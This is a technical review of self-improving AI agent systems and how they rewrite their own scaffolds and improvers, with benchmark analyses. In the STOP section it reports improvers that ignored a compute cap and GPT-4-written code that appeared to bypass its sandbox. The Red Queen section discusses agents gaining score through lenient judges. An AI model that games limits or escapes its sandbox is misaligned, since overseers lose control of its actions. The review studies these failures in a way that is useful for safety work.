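Accepting one edit per round, as long as it passed the validity checks, raised the score by about 22 points. Choosing by test score added another 10 but took up to 2,100 agent runs. Some of those 10 points probably come from overfitting to the benchmark, because the resulting agent did worse than ELITE's agent on both other benchmarks.

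This seems to contradict He's analysis of DGM, in which selection accounted for most of the improvement. The quality of the edits may explain the difference. The 2024 model that DGM used rarely produced a child much better than its parent, while in the ELITE round that Ren and colleagues scored, six of seven children gained at least 17 points. A search needs tests to find the good edits when most are useless or harmful, but when most edits help, it mainly needs to avoid the broken ones, and a check that takes little compute can catch many of those.

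The starting agent matters too. ELITE began with DGM's deliberately simple agent, which leaves obvious improvements for a current model to make. The first accepted child reached 81.7%, and four more added a net 5 points, with two of them lowering the score. Selection should be more useful at that stage, when good edits are rarer. ELITE also improved an established scaffold, mini-swe-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7% to 83.3% on the same tasks without using any task scores. Ren and colleagues didn't run DGM or HGM from that scaffold, so it is unclear how much selection would have added.

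## Making the improvement procedure itself editable

Most of the systems so far can rewrite an agent but not the procedure that improves it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, o1 follows fixed instructions. If those instructions lead o1 to miss some kind of weakness, o1 will keep missing it, however good the agent gets at fixing bugs.

Adding a second program to improve the improver only moves the limit up a level, because someone has to write that program too, and the same is true of a third. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an infinite regress and avoids it by putting the improver inside the program it edits, so that one program can change both how it solves tasks and how it makes changes. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to work by Schmidhuber in 1987, in which an evolutionary process acted on learning procedures as well as on solutions. Promptbreeder,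 which evolves its own mutation prompts, is a small version of the idea that works only on text.

Coding agents avoid part of the problem because modifying themselves takes the same skill as their task. Other agents lack this overlap. If an agent were scored on writing poetry, getting better at poetry would not make it better at rewriting its own program, so that skill would have to improve some other way.

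### STOP: an improver that works on its own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-4 in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They started from a short program called the seed improver, which takes a piece of code, a function that scores the code (the utility) and access to a language model. The program prompts the model for several better versions of the code, scores them and returns the best.

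The improver is itself a piece of code, so it can work on its own source. It only needs a score for improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility:

û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

D is a set of tasks, each with a utility u and a starting solution s, and L is the language model. To score an improver I, the system runs it on every task and averages the scores of the solutions it returns. Each round of self-improvement is then

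Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The old improver appears twice on the right, as the program that runs and as the code it tries to improve. The result takes over both roles in the next round.

The main task was learning parity with noise. A program receives ten-bit strings, each labeled by whether certain hidden positions contain an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. When GPT-4 works on the improver, it receives the improver's code and a general description of the meta-utility but not the parity task, so it can't write a parity solver into the improver.

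Over five runs with GPT-4, average accuracy on new puzzles rose during the first three rounds. GPT-4 often proposed beam search, which keeps several of the best solutions and develops each. It also proposed genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. One improver from the tenth round kept the three best solutions and switched between refining them and prompting the model for more random ideas.

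Weaker models made the improver worse on average. Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. With the open model Mixtral, the improver declined more slowly, mostly because the edits were small and harmless. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but wrote faulty code for them. Some of its edits did little damage to a short solution but broke the longer improver. In other runs, most edits did harm, so an improver that returned its input unchanged got the best score, and once the system selected it, no further improvement was possible.

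Zelikman and colleagues also took an improver that had gone through four rounds on the parity puzzle and tried it on five new problems:

| Problem | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment (modified) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
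| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version did better on all five, so its advantage was not limited to parity puzzles. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts, because the seed improver uses only one round of suggestions from the model, while methods such as beam search use many. On the parity puzzle, a simple loop that repeated the seed's procedure until the budget ran out scored 64.2%, compared with about 61% for the seed. The table doesn't include this loop, though 54 points on 3-SAT would be a large gain from repetition alone.

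When the system didn't strictly enforce the cap on model calls, the search also selected improvers that ignored it, because they scored better. In one early version of the parity task, an improver returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scorer computed an accuracy of over 1,000%. In a separate test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 improvers, and 0.42% of them appeared to bypass the sandbox, the restricted environment for running generated code. A warning in the code didn't reduce the rate.

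STOP assumes that an improver that writes better puzzle solvers will also write better improvers. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this may not hold, since the meta-utility measures an improver only by its results on the tasks. STOP also keeps only one improver at a time, so one bad round can spoil the next.

### Gödel Agent: editing a running program

STOP produces a new program in each round, while *Gödel Agent* (2024) describes an agent that rewrites itself in memory as it runs. Because Python lets a running program replace its own functions, the agent can read its current code, write a new version of a function and use it from the next step on. It can even replace the function that decides what to change. The agent starts with a high-level goal and has to write all the code for the task itself. Edits take effect immediately, so if one goes wrong, the damaged program has to repair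 itself.

According to the limitations section, an agent that can rewrite all of its code at the start may lose that ability as it adds more, because it may need far more intelligence to understand itself. The same problem would apply to any self-editing program. Nobody had thoroughly explored when an agent would reach that point. The experiments served mainly to show that the design is feasible.

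### Hyperagents: one program with two parts

In a hyperagent, the meta agent may edit itself as well as the task agent. Zhang and colleagues combined this design with the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine in a paper published in March 2026 and revised in November.

The first hyperagent is very simple. Its task agent sends the task to the model in one call and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a shell, a file editor and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations remaining.

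In each iteration, the system picks a parent, whose meta agent edits a copy of the whole program to produce a child. The system then tests the child's task agent and adds the child to the archive. It selects parents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, but compares each score with the average of the three best versions' scores instead of with 50%. The search doesn't test the child's meta agent directly, so a better meta agent can spread only if the task agent in the same program scores well enough for that program to sometimes be picked as a parent. The meta agent spreads faster if the program's children also score well.

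The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, the code that extracts answers, and the number and order of model calls. It can't change the base model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety and to keep the runs comparable. They accept that every real system has some limit on what it can change, and present hyperagents as extending that limit.

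The scores here are medians of five runs per method. With an editable improver and the same models as the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Polyglot score rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on the 50 search tasks and from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full set. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 0.142 to 0.307 on the full set. The editable improver had no clear advantage on coding, but it did about as well without handwritten advice on how to improve a coding agent.

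The other main experiment combined two tasks in one run of 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the code that tells a learning algorithm how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. The search tasks ask for a robot that walks forward, and the held-out task asks for one that raises its torso as high as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the edits and designed the rewards, and GPT-4o reviewed the papers. These are the held-out scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

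| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customized by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
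| Earlier hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

A run of this kind used about 84 million tokens, 33 million of them for the edits.

### How much of the gain is learning the format

The starting agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. GPT-4o can guess whether a paper is good, but the answer had to be exactly "accept" or "reject", and nothing in the starting code ensured that. An early edit in the best agent's lineage fixed this by requiring the answer to be one lowercase word.

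A reviewer that answers in the right format can score about one half without any judgment. Zhang and colleagues describe a version that accepted 99% of the papers and was right on 49% of them. So roughly two thirds of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 could come from answering in the right format, and the rest from better decisions. The remainder still matters because it puts the median run above the hand-made reviewer's 0.630. That margin is uncertain because the test has only 100 papers, which gives a single score a standard error of about 4.5 points.

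The robot scores need the same correction. At first, most of the reward functions crashed or failed to train a useful robot. A reward function that rewards only height trains the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The hyperagents' 0.372 is only slightly higher, but their robots almost always learned to jump, which is harder to discover because the robot first has to crouch. The customized Darwin Gödel Machine often got stuck on standing tall.

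These details also weaken the comparison with a fixed meta agent. Even with 100 iterations, the starting meta agent usually failed to produce a task agent that could answer in the right format. It is therefore a very weak baseline, as was the first agent when it served as the fixed designer in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. The comparison shows that a meta agent with a one-sentence instruction should be allowed to improve, but not how well a well-designed fixed one would have done.

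The customized Darwin Gödel Machine is the better test of that. Zhang and colleagues rewrote its diagnosis instructions by hand to suit tasks other than coding, and the diagnosis step stayed fixed during the run. The hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference is statistically significant. With five runs per method, only a very consistent difference could reach significance. The paper uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives an exact two-sided p-value of 0.0625 even if one method scores higher in all five pairs. The differences that the paper reports as significant presumably rest on a one-sided or approximate version of the test. Hyperagents may well be better than the customized system, but the safer conclusion is that they did about as well without the hand customization.

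Most of the changes that improved the best reviewer were to its prompt. One version told the model to be a "rigorous and critical" reviewer. The meta agent later concluded that instructions about attitude were unreliable, and introduced a procedure in which the model first lists weaknesses from a checklist and then applies rules for accepting or rejecting. On the robot task, the most useful edit was a list of the variables the simulator provides, because the model had kept inventing others. A prompt optimizer such as GEPA might have found many of these changes, but the experiments don't include one.

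### Measuring whether the meta agent got better

A high task score can't show whether the meta agent improved, so Zhang and colleagues measured that separately. Their measure, improvement@k or imp@k, fixes a meta agent M and gives it k attempts to improve a task agent A:

imp@k = (score of the best agent that M produces in k attempts) − (score of A)

M can't change itself during the test. In the experiments, k was 50. The researchers picked the best agent by its score on validation tasks, then measured it on held-out tasks.

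The researchers used a task that the hyperagents had never seen, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent gives each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and its score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robots. They chose it by how much its descendants had improved on it, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and gave later generations less weight. A child's ten-point improvement counted as six points, and a grandchild's as 3.6.

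They then transferred the whole hyperagent, only one of its parts, or neither. Whatever they left out, they replaced with the starting version:

| What they transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
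| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

All ten runs with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.54, while only one of the ten runs without one gained more than 0.2. This is the strongest result in the paper, because the meta agent had learned on papers and robots but still helped with grading mathematics. Agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0 in the same test.

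The starting task agent again scored 0.0 because it answered in the wrong form, but fixing the format can't account for the whole gain. According to notes that the best grader later added to its own prompt, about 35% of solutions deserve full marks and about 35% deserve none, so a grader that always gave one of those two grades would score about 0.35. The transferred meta agents built graders that did much better than that. However, the baseline was still the one-sentence starting instruction, and nobody has tested whether a person could match these graders by adding a page of good advice to it.

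A longer experiment suggests that the advantage is mostly faster early improvement. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite themselves for 200 iterations on the grading task. Those that began with the transferred program improved faster at first, but those that began from scratch nearly caught up. The first group reached 0.640 (0.550–0.720) and the second 0.610 (0.510–0.680), a difference that isn't statistically significant.

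The 0.640 is also barely higher than the 0.630 from the earlier test, which ran a quarter as many iterations with a frozen meta agent. If better meta agents kept producing still better ones, the longer run should have beaten the earlier one by more. Zhang and colleagues argue that gains get harder to make as scores rise, and they report that improvement levels off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and scoring never change. They describe self-accelerating improvement as a long-term aim and say these experiments don't establish it.

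Hyperagents can also build on good existing work. Starting from the hand-made grader ProofAutoGrader and a transferred meta agent, the search raised the held-out score from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the search tasks, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader recognizes more of the partly correct solutions but slightly fewer of the fully correct ones.

### Memory and performance tracking

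The transferred meta agents contained several tools that no one had asked for. One was a performance tracker that saved every version's score and compared the average of the last five with that of the five before. Another was a memory file of dated notes that later versions read before making changes.

The notes contain explanations and plans as well as scores. According to the notes from one run, version 55 judged papers with 63% accuracy but rejected too many, and version 64 was more balanced at 61%. Version 66 then fell to 52% because it accepted 94% of the papers. The explanation given is that an edit had overcorrected, and that phrases in it such as "critical yet fair" made the reviewer lenient. The proposed fix is to combine the strictness of version 55 with the balance of version 64.

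Some meta agents added a check for reviewers that gave the same answer almost every time. Others planned around the number of iterations left, making large changes early and only safe fixes near the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 presumably knew these ordinary engineering practices from training, but the search still had to turn them into code that later versions would use.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer result to the memory and tracking, but they base this on reading the code, not on an experiment. The transfer test shows that the meta agent as a whole made the difference. To find out which part mattered, someone would have to rerun the test without the memory or the tracker.

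### Letting the agent choose parents

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues also made the rule for picking parents editable. The search began with random selection, and the newest version in the archive could rewrite the rule. In all five runs, the agents soon arrived at a version of a well-known method called upper confidence bound, which adds to each score a bonus that is larger for versions with few children:

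score + w · √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

N is the total number of children so far, n is the number this version has, and w sets the size of the bonus. Later revisions of the rule added bonuses for diversity and recent success, and some increased exploration when progress stalled.

The average held-out score on papers and robots was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the order is what one would expect. A selection rule can be judged only over a whole search, so an agent has little chance to learn which one works.

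### Evolving the judge as well

Making the scoring editable is riskier, because the easiest way for an agent to get a higher score is to get a more lenient judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change the judge without letting the agents make it more lenient. Each version in the system's archive contains task agents, judges and a meta agent, all of them editable. The search runs in stages, and a single frozen judge scores every task agent within a stage. At the end of the stage, the system tests the frozen judge and its challengers on examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. A challenger takes over only if it does better. The system then deletes the old judge's scores, since scores from different judges aren't comparable. The agents can now edit the judges, but they still can't edit the examples,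 which people choose.

The method is most useful for tasks without a benchmark. No test can score a newly written research paper, so an automated reviewer does it instead. In one run, a fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the paper-writing agent's validation papers and could no longer distinguish better writers from worse ones. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by an agent from a search with evolving reviewers, compared with 21.8% for an agent from a fixed-reviewer search that used about the same resources. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving search, but the gap is about as large without it. No human reviewer read the papers, so the result shows only that automated reviewers accept more of them.

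Automated reviewers can also favor machine-written text. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each and was 80% accurate on human papers, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

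There is little evidence that an extra judge helps on coding tasks, where tests already provide a score. The researchers added an evolving code reviewer to a search on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, using GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The best agent from this search solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the best agent from a search without the reviewer. Each method was run only once. On Polyglot, with GPT-5.5, the scores were 71.7% with the reviewer and 69.9% without it, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

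## Rewriting the scaffold of current agents, before and during their work

Most of the searches so far end before anyone uses the agent. A team with a working agent can also let it edit its scaffold between tasks or during one. Between tasks, the system can test an edit on many examples before keeping it, but the edit has to suit all of them. An agent working on a task can tailor an edit to that problem, but it usually has no scores to show whether the edit helps.

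### Self-Harness: small edits between tasks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, describe a loop in which a model edits the scaffold it runs in, without help from a stronger model. The starting agent has a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. It may change only one configuration file, which sets its instructions, its tools and what happens after repeated errors. Each round has three stages:

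1. **Find failure patterns.** The agent attempts a group of tasks, and the system labels each failure with what the test rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and the general habit behind it. Failures go into the same group only if all three labels match. Two runs that both timed out might need different fixes, because one kept repeating a command and the other waited for a download.
2. **Propose small edits.** The same model reads these patterns, a record of behavior worth preserving and summaries of earlier edits. It writes several different edits, each aimed at one pattern and one part of the scaffold. It should skip failures that come from a hard task or from the model's own limits.
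3. **Run regression tests.** The system tests each edited copy on the first group of tasks and on a second group whose logs the model never sees. It accepts an edit that passes at least as many tasks as the parent in both groups and more in at least one. It then merges the accepted edits.

These are the scores on the second group, before and after:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
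|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5% → 61.9% | 34.8% → 40.9% | 45.6% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8% → 38.1% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| GLM-5 | 42.9% → 57.1% | 48.5% → 50.0% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

Zhang and colleagues call the second group held-out, but its scores determine which edits are kept, so an independent test would need a third group. The Terminal-Bench group is also small. The percentages imply 21 tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax went from 17 successes to 26 out of 42. It gained only 7 points on the tasks whose logs it had studied, which suggests that some of the 21-point gain was luck. GLM-5's gain on AppWorld, over 90 tasks, is too large to be explained by luck.

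The acceptance rule also lets through many edits that have no effect. Such an edit will match or beat its parent on each group about half the time, so it passes both a little over a quarter of the time. Repeating the tests helps catch harmful edits but not useless ones, which build up in the prompt. Requiring a minimum gain would catch more of the useless edits.

Many of the accepted edits are reminders. In one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen wrote the required script, failed several times to edit it, deleted it and stopped. An accepted edit adds a message after a tool error, telling the model to create any missing file immediately. With the edited scaffold, the agent wrote the script again, fixed it and checked its output. For MiniMax, a new rule triggers after 50 tool messages, instructing the model to stop repeating itself, summarize what it knows and take the smallest remaining step.

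Such reminders may help less when the scaffold is already good. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that when Self-Harness started from mini-SWE-agent and used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the resulting scaffold scored 73.5% on DeepSWE, compared with 73.2% for the original. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found that evolving the scaffold did not consistently beat making extra attempts with a similar budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

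### How well models build and evolve scaffolds

*HarnessDev* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which a model has to build a scaffold almost from nothing and then improve it. Six models each started with a seed program that could parse replies and register tools but scored zero because it had no loop to run an agent. Each model built three scaffolds for each kind of work and then ran them itself.

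Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an average score of 67.8, compared with 86.2 for scaffolds built by people. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 55.6, GPT-5.5 55.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro 45.2, Qwen 3.7 Max 44.0 and Seed 2.0 Pro 22.8. The gap depends heavily on the kind of work. Opus's scaffold scored 52.4% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, where the human-built one scored 92.2%. On MLE-bench, which consists of machine-learning competitions, it won medals in 32.9% of cases, compared with 24.0%. (The average seems to leave out MLE-bench, since the human-built scaffolds' other four scores average exactly 86.2.)

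These scores mix skill at building a scaffold with skill at using it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ran Opus's scaffold, the score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 69.3% to 33.0%. Opus may have built a scaffold that suits only Opus, or Gemini may be worse at these tasks. Running Gemini in a human-built scaffold would help distinguish these explanations.

In the second stage, the models revised their own scaffolds for ten rounds. These are the gains in points for four of them:

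| Model | Tasks visible during revision | Held-out tasks | Held-out tasks, run by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |

DeepSeek and Qwen gained most on the visible tasks, but little of that gain carried over to the held-out ones. The models were also poor at choosing when to stop. Only two of the nine versions they declared final matched the best held-out score that the same model had reached. Wu and colleagues describe the gains as unstable and strongly dependent on which model runs the scaffold.

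The model that edits a scaffold also seems to matter more than the coding tool it uses. Scale Labs found this in 111 runs with five models on HarnessOpt-Bench, which withholds the final test tasks throughout the search.

### Live-SWE-agent: writing tools during a task

An agent can avoid the search by making the tools it needs as it works. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is the shell. It keeps the same loop but adds instructions for writing tools, each of which is a script that the agent saves and runs. After every step, a short message prompts the model to consider whether a new or better tool would help.

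Some of the tools are general. The agent often writes an editor that warns when the text to replace isn't in the file, whereas the standard shell command `sed` reports success even if it changed nothing. Other tools are made for a single bug. While working on a library catalogue, the agent wrote a script to display catalogue records, including binary files that the tests used, in a readable form. It could hardly have planned that script before looking at the problem.

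The tools disappear when the task ends, so they aren't self-modifications, though Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful ones for later tasks.

On all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, tool-writing helped each of four models from 2025:

| Model | Fixed scaffold | With tool-writing | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
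| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

On SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.8% of tasks when it could write tools, compared with 43.6% in SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines with editing tools that people designed.

The gains are modest, but so are those of some large searches. With GPT-5 mini on the same 500 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent scored 61.4% after 8,000 tests. Live-SWE-agent scored 63.0% with no search, and the unmodified mini-SWE-agent scored 59.8%. The test conditions may have differed, but a better starting scaffold could evidently have achieved much of what that search did.

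The evidence that the tools themselves produce the gain is weaker. On 50 tasks with Sonnet 4.5, the fixed scaffold solved 62%. Adding instructions for writing tools raised this to 64%, and adding the message after each step raised it to 76%, although the agent made only slightly more tools per task (3.3, up from 2.9). Xia and colleagues think the message leads to tools that fit the problem better. It could also help by making the model stop and think, and a message that never mentions tools would test that. The total gain of 14 points is probably inflated, since it was 4.8 points on the full 500 tasks.

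A weak model can do much worse with this freedom. GPT-5 nano fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 tasks, because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

### Organon: revising the method during a long search

Longer tasks give an agent time to see whether a change is working. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), built at Huawei, searches for better programs, such as faster code for graphics chips or entries for programming contests. It produces a batch of candidates, examines the results, and may then rewrite how it chooses which earlier programs to build on, instructs its helper agents, stores notes or tests candidates. The official scoring and the budget of 100 candidates stay fixed.

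With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Organon revised itself on all 21 tasks. The first revision came after a median of four candidates, and a run had a median of 11 revisions. On 14 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first revision. This is weak evidence that revising helps, because about 96 of the 100 candidates in a typical run also came after the first revision. A search that never revised itself might well make most of its progress after the fourth candidate too.

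The comparison with other search systems is more useful. On ten contest problems, Organon averaged 2,479 points, compared with 2,056 for EvoX, which can revise only certain parts of its search. Organon scored higher on all ten, but did worse than EvoX on two separate geometry problems. The systems used the same model and number of candidates, but Organon may have used more tokens to study its own results. Ahmed and colleagues did not run Organon with revisions switched off, leaving such tests to future work.

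At least some of the agent's revisions seem to have mattered. On one contest problem, the agent found that large redesigns had worked only when they started from programs shorter than about 27 kilobytes. Its rule of keeping the highest scorers had deleted all the short programs, so it changed the rule to protect the best short one. On another problem, the agent had written a rule backwards and was keeping the five weakest programs. After correcting the rule, it recovered a discarded program, and the eventual winner descended from it.

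### Prime Agent and Continual Harness

Prime Agent (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an open-source scaffold from the company Prime Intellect, lets an agent keep what it learns while working. It gives the model one tool, a Python session that stays open for the whole task. The model can store a long document in a variable and search it with code instead of reading all of it. The model can also call a function to start copies of itself as subagents.

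A component called Continual Harness stores four kinds of material that the agent can edit: notes added to the prompt, facts, reusable procedures and descriptions of subagents. Edits take effect only between turns. For each edit, the system records what triggered it and what it should achieve, and keeps the old version. The agent can't change the base prompt. Edits normally last for one session, but the agent can request that later sessions inherit them. Edits that later sessions inherit are true self-modifications.

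In Prime Intellect's announcement, Karten, Zhang and Thomas report that Opus 5 scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 30%. They caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold. They used published scores as the reference because the company's own runs in Claude Code and Codex scored lower than Anthropic and OpenAI had reported. The result also doesn't show that self-editing helped, since the open Python session and the subagents could account for the gain.

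Prime Agent's lead is much smaller elsewhere. Across nine tests with long documents or long outputs, Opus 5 scored higher in Prime Agent than in Claude Code on six, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in Prime Agent than in Codex on six, mostly by small margins. GLM-5.2 gained more, but its developers had not trained it to use Pi, the comparison scaffold. In multi-day runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, the scaffold made little difference to the final records.

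### Edit size, regression tests and logs

How large an edit to allow depends on whether the scaffold already works. If it does, small edits are safer because a tester can tell which change caused a drop in performance and remove it. There is similar evidence in Organon's logs for one contest problem, although those edits were to candidate programs and not to the scaffold. Edits of 20 to 140 lines improved the program in 24 of 61 attempts, and larger ones in 1 of 11. But small edits are a slow way to build missing parts, such as the main loop that HarnessDev's seed program lacked.

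An edit made between tasks should pass regression tests before acceptance, including tests on tasks that the parent already solves. Merged edits should be tested again, since two edits that each help can still conflict. Self-Harness's published algorithm omits this second check and makes the merged version the new baseline without comparing it with the old one.

A full set of regression tests is rarely practical during a task. *TTHE* (Nie et al., 2026) evolves scaffolds at this stage and identifies the reliability of substitute signals from the agent's own runs as a central challenge. Organon makes a change between batches, monitors the next batch and withdraws the change if it doesn't help. On one problem, it reversed a switch to another model after ten candidates had brought no gain and taken more than twice as long. For shorter tasks, it seems sensible to keep an edit within the session,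 as Continual Harness does by default, and let later tasks inherit it only after it passes regression tests.

Ren and colleagues list easy reversal as one advantage of changing a scaffold instead of a model's weights, but how easy a change is to reverse depends on the records kept of it. Self-Harness logs the failure behind each edit, the part it changed, the expected effect, the risks, the test results and the decision. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also have the agent predict what each edit will do, and check the prediction in the next round. An edit that raises the score for a reason the agent didn't predict is worth testing again.

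Restoring the old code is not always enough, because a bad edit can also leave false notes or delete good work. Organon could recover from its backwards rule only because it had kept a record of every program, including the discarded ones. Prime Agent similarly writes its session history to an append-only file. With such a record, a developer can see what an agent did while running a faulty version and repair the damage.

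## Testing whether the gains carry over to other models and tasks

A scaffold that passes every regression test may still be useless with a new base model or a different kind of task. To test this, researchers freeze the finished scaffold and change the base model, the tasks or both. They also have to run the starting scaffold under the new conditions, because a high score may only mean that the new model is better or the new tasks are easier.

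If a gain carries over to new tasks, the search found better ways for this model to work, not just features of one benchmark. When the same edits also help a different model, they do more than compensate for one model's quirks, though they may still be specific to the benchmark. For example, a prompt that explains how a benchmark grades answers would help almost any model on that benchmark but not on other tasks. A gain that carries over to a new model on new tasks is the best evidence of a general improvement, but if the gain disappears, the test can't show which change was responsible.

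### The Darwin and Huxley machines

Zhang and colleagues moved the best agents from their two Darwin Gödel Machine searches to other models and to the other benchmark:

| Search | Test | Base model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (as in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
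| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | apparently o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini (as in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | apparently Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The paper concludes that the improvements generalize across models on both benchmarks. This is fair for SWE-bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained even more than the model used in the search, probably because the crude starting agent had limited its performance.

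The Polyglot results don't fit the conclusion. Each Claude model gained about three tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance, while o3-mini gained about 37. After the search, o3-mini scored about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with the starting agent. The search may mainly have fixed a problem that o3-mini had with the starting agent and the Claude models did not.

The two tests that move an agent to the other benchmark seem to change the model too, since the starting scores match those of the model normally used on each benchmark. On Polyglot, the agent evolved on SWE-bench came within four tasks of the one evolved on Polyglot. This may be weaker evidence of generality than it looks, because if o3-mini had some particular trouble with the starting agent, any scaffold that removed it would show a similar gain. Running the SWE-bench agent with Claude on Polyglot would help settle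 this. On SWE-bench, the agent evolved on Polyglot solved nine more of the 200 tasks than the starting agent, compared with a gain of 60 from the search on SWE-bench. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing one file from scratch, so a search there is unlikely to produce tools for large repositories.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a search on Polyglot's Python exercises alone. The resulting agent did about as well in the other languages as the agent from the full search, so the changes at least weren't specific to Python.

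The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent came from a search on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5 mini, where it gained 8.2 points. Wang and colleagues then tested it on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 tasks that the two benchmarks share. With the same model, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, so a good part of the gain carried over to new tasks of the same type. The hand-built SWE-agent solved 39.6%, one task fewer.

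With GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, the evolved agent solved 48.8%, compared with 48.3% for SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet. This shows that the evolved agent works well with a stronger model, but the whole increase from 40.1% could come from the model, because there is no score for the starting agent running GPT-5. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini, the evolved agent solved 27.0% of SWE-bench-Live Lite, a set of more recent tasks. That beat the previous best leaderboard entry, 24.7%, but the model could again explain the result, because there is no score for the starting agent.

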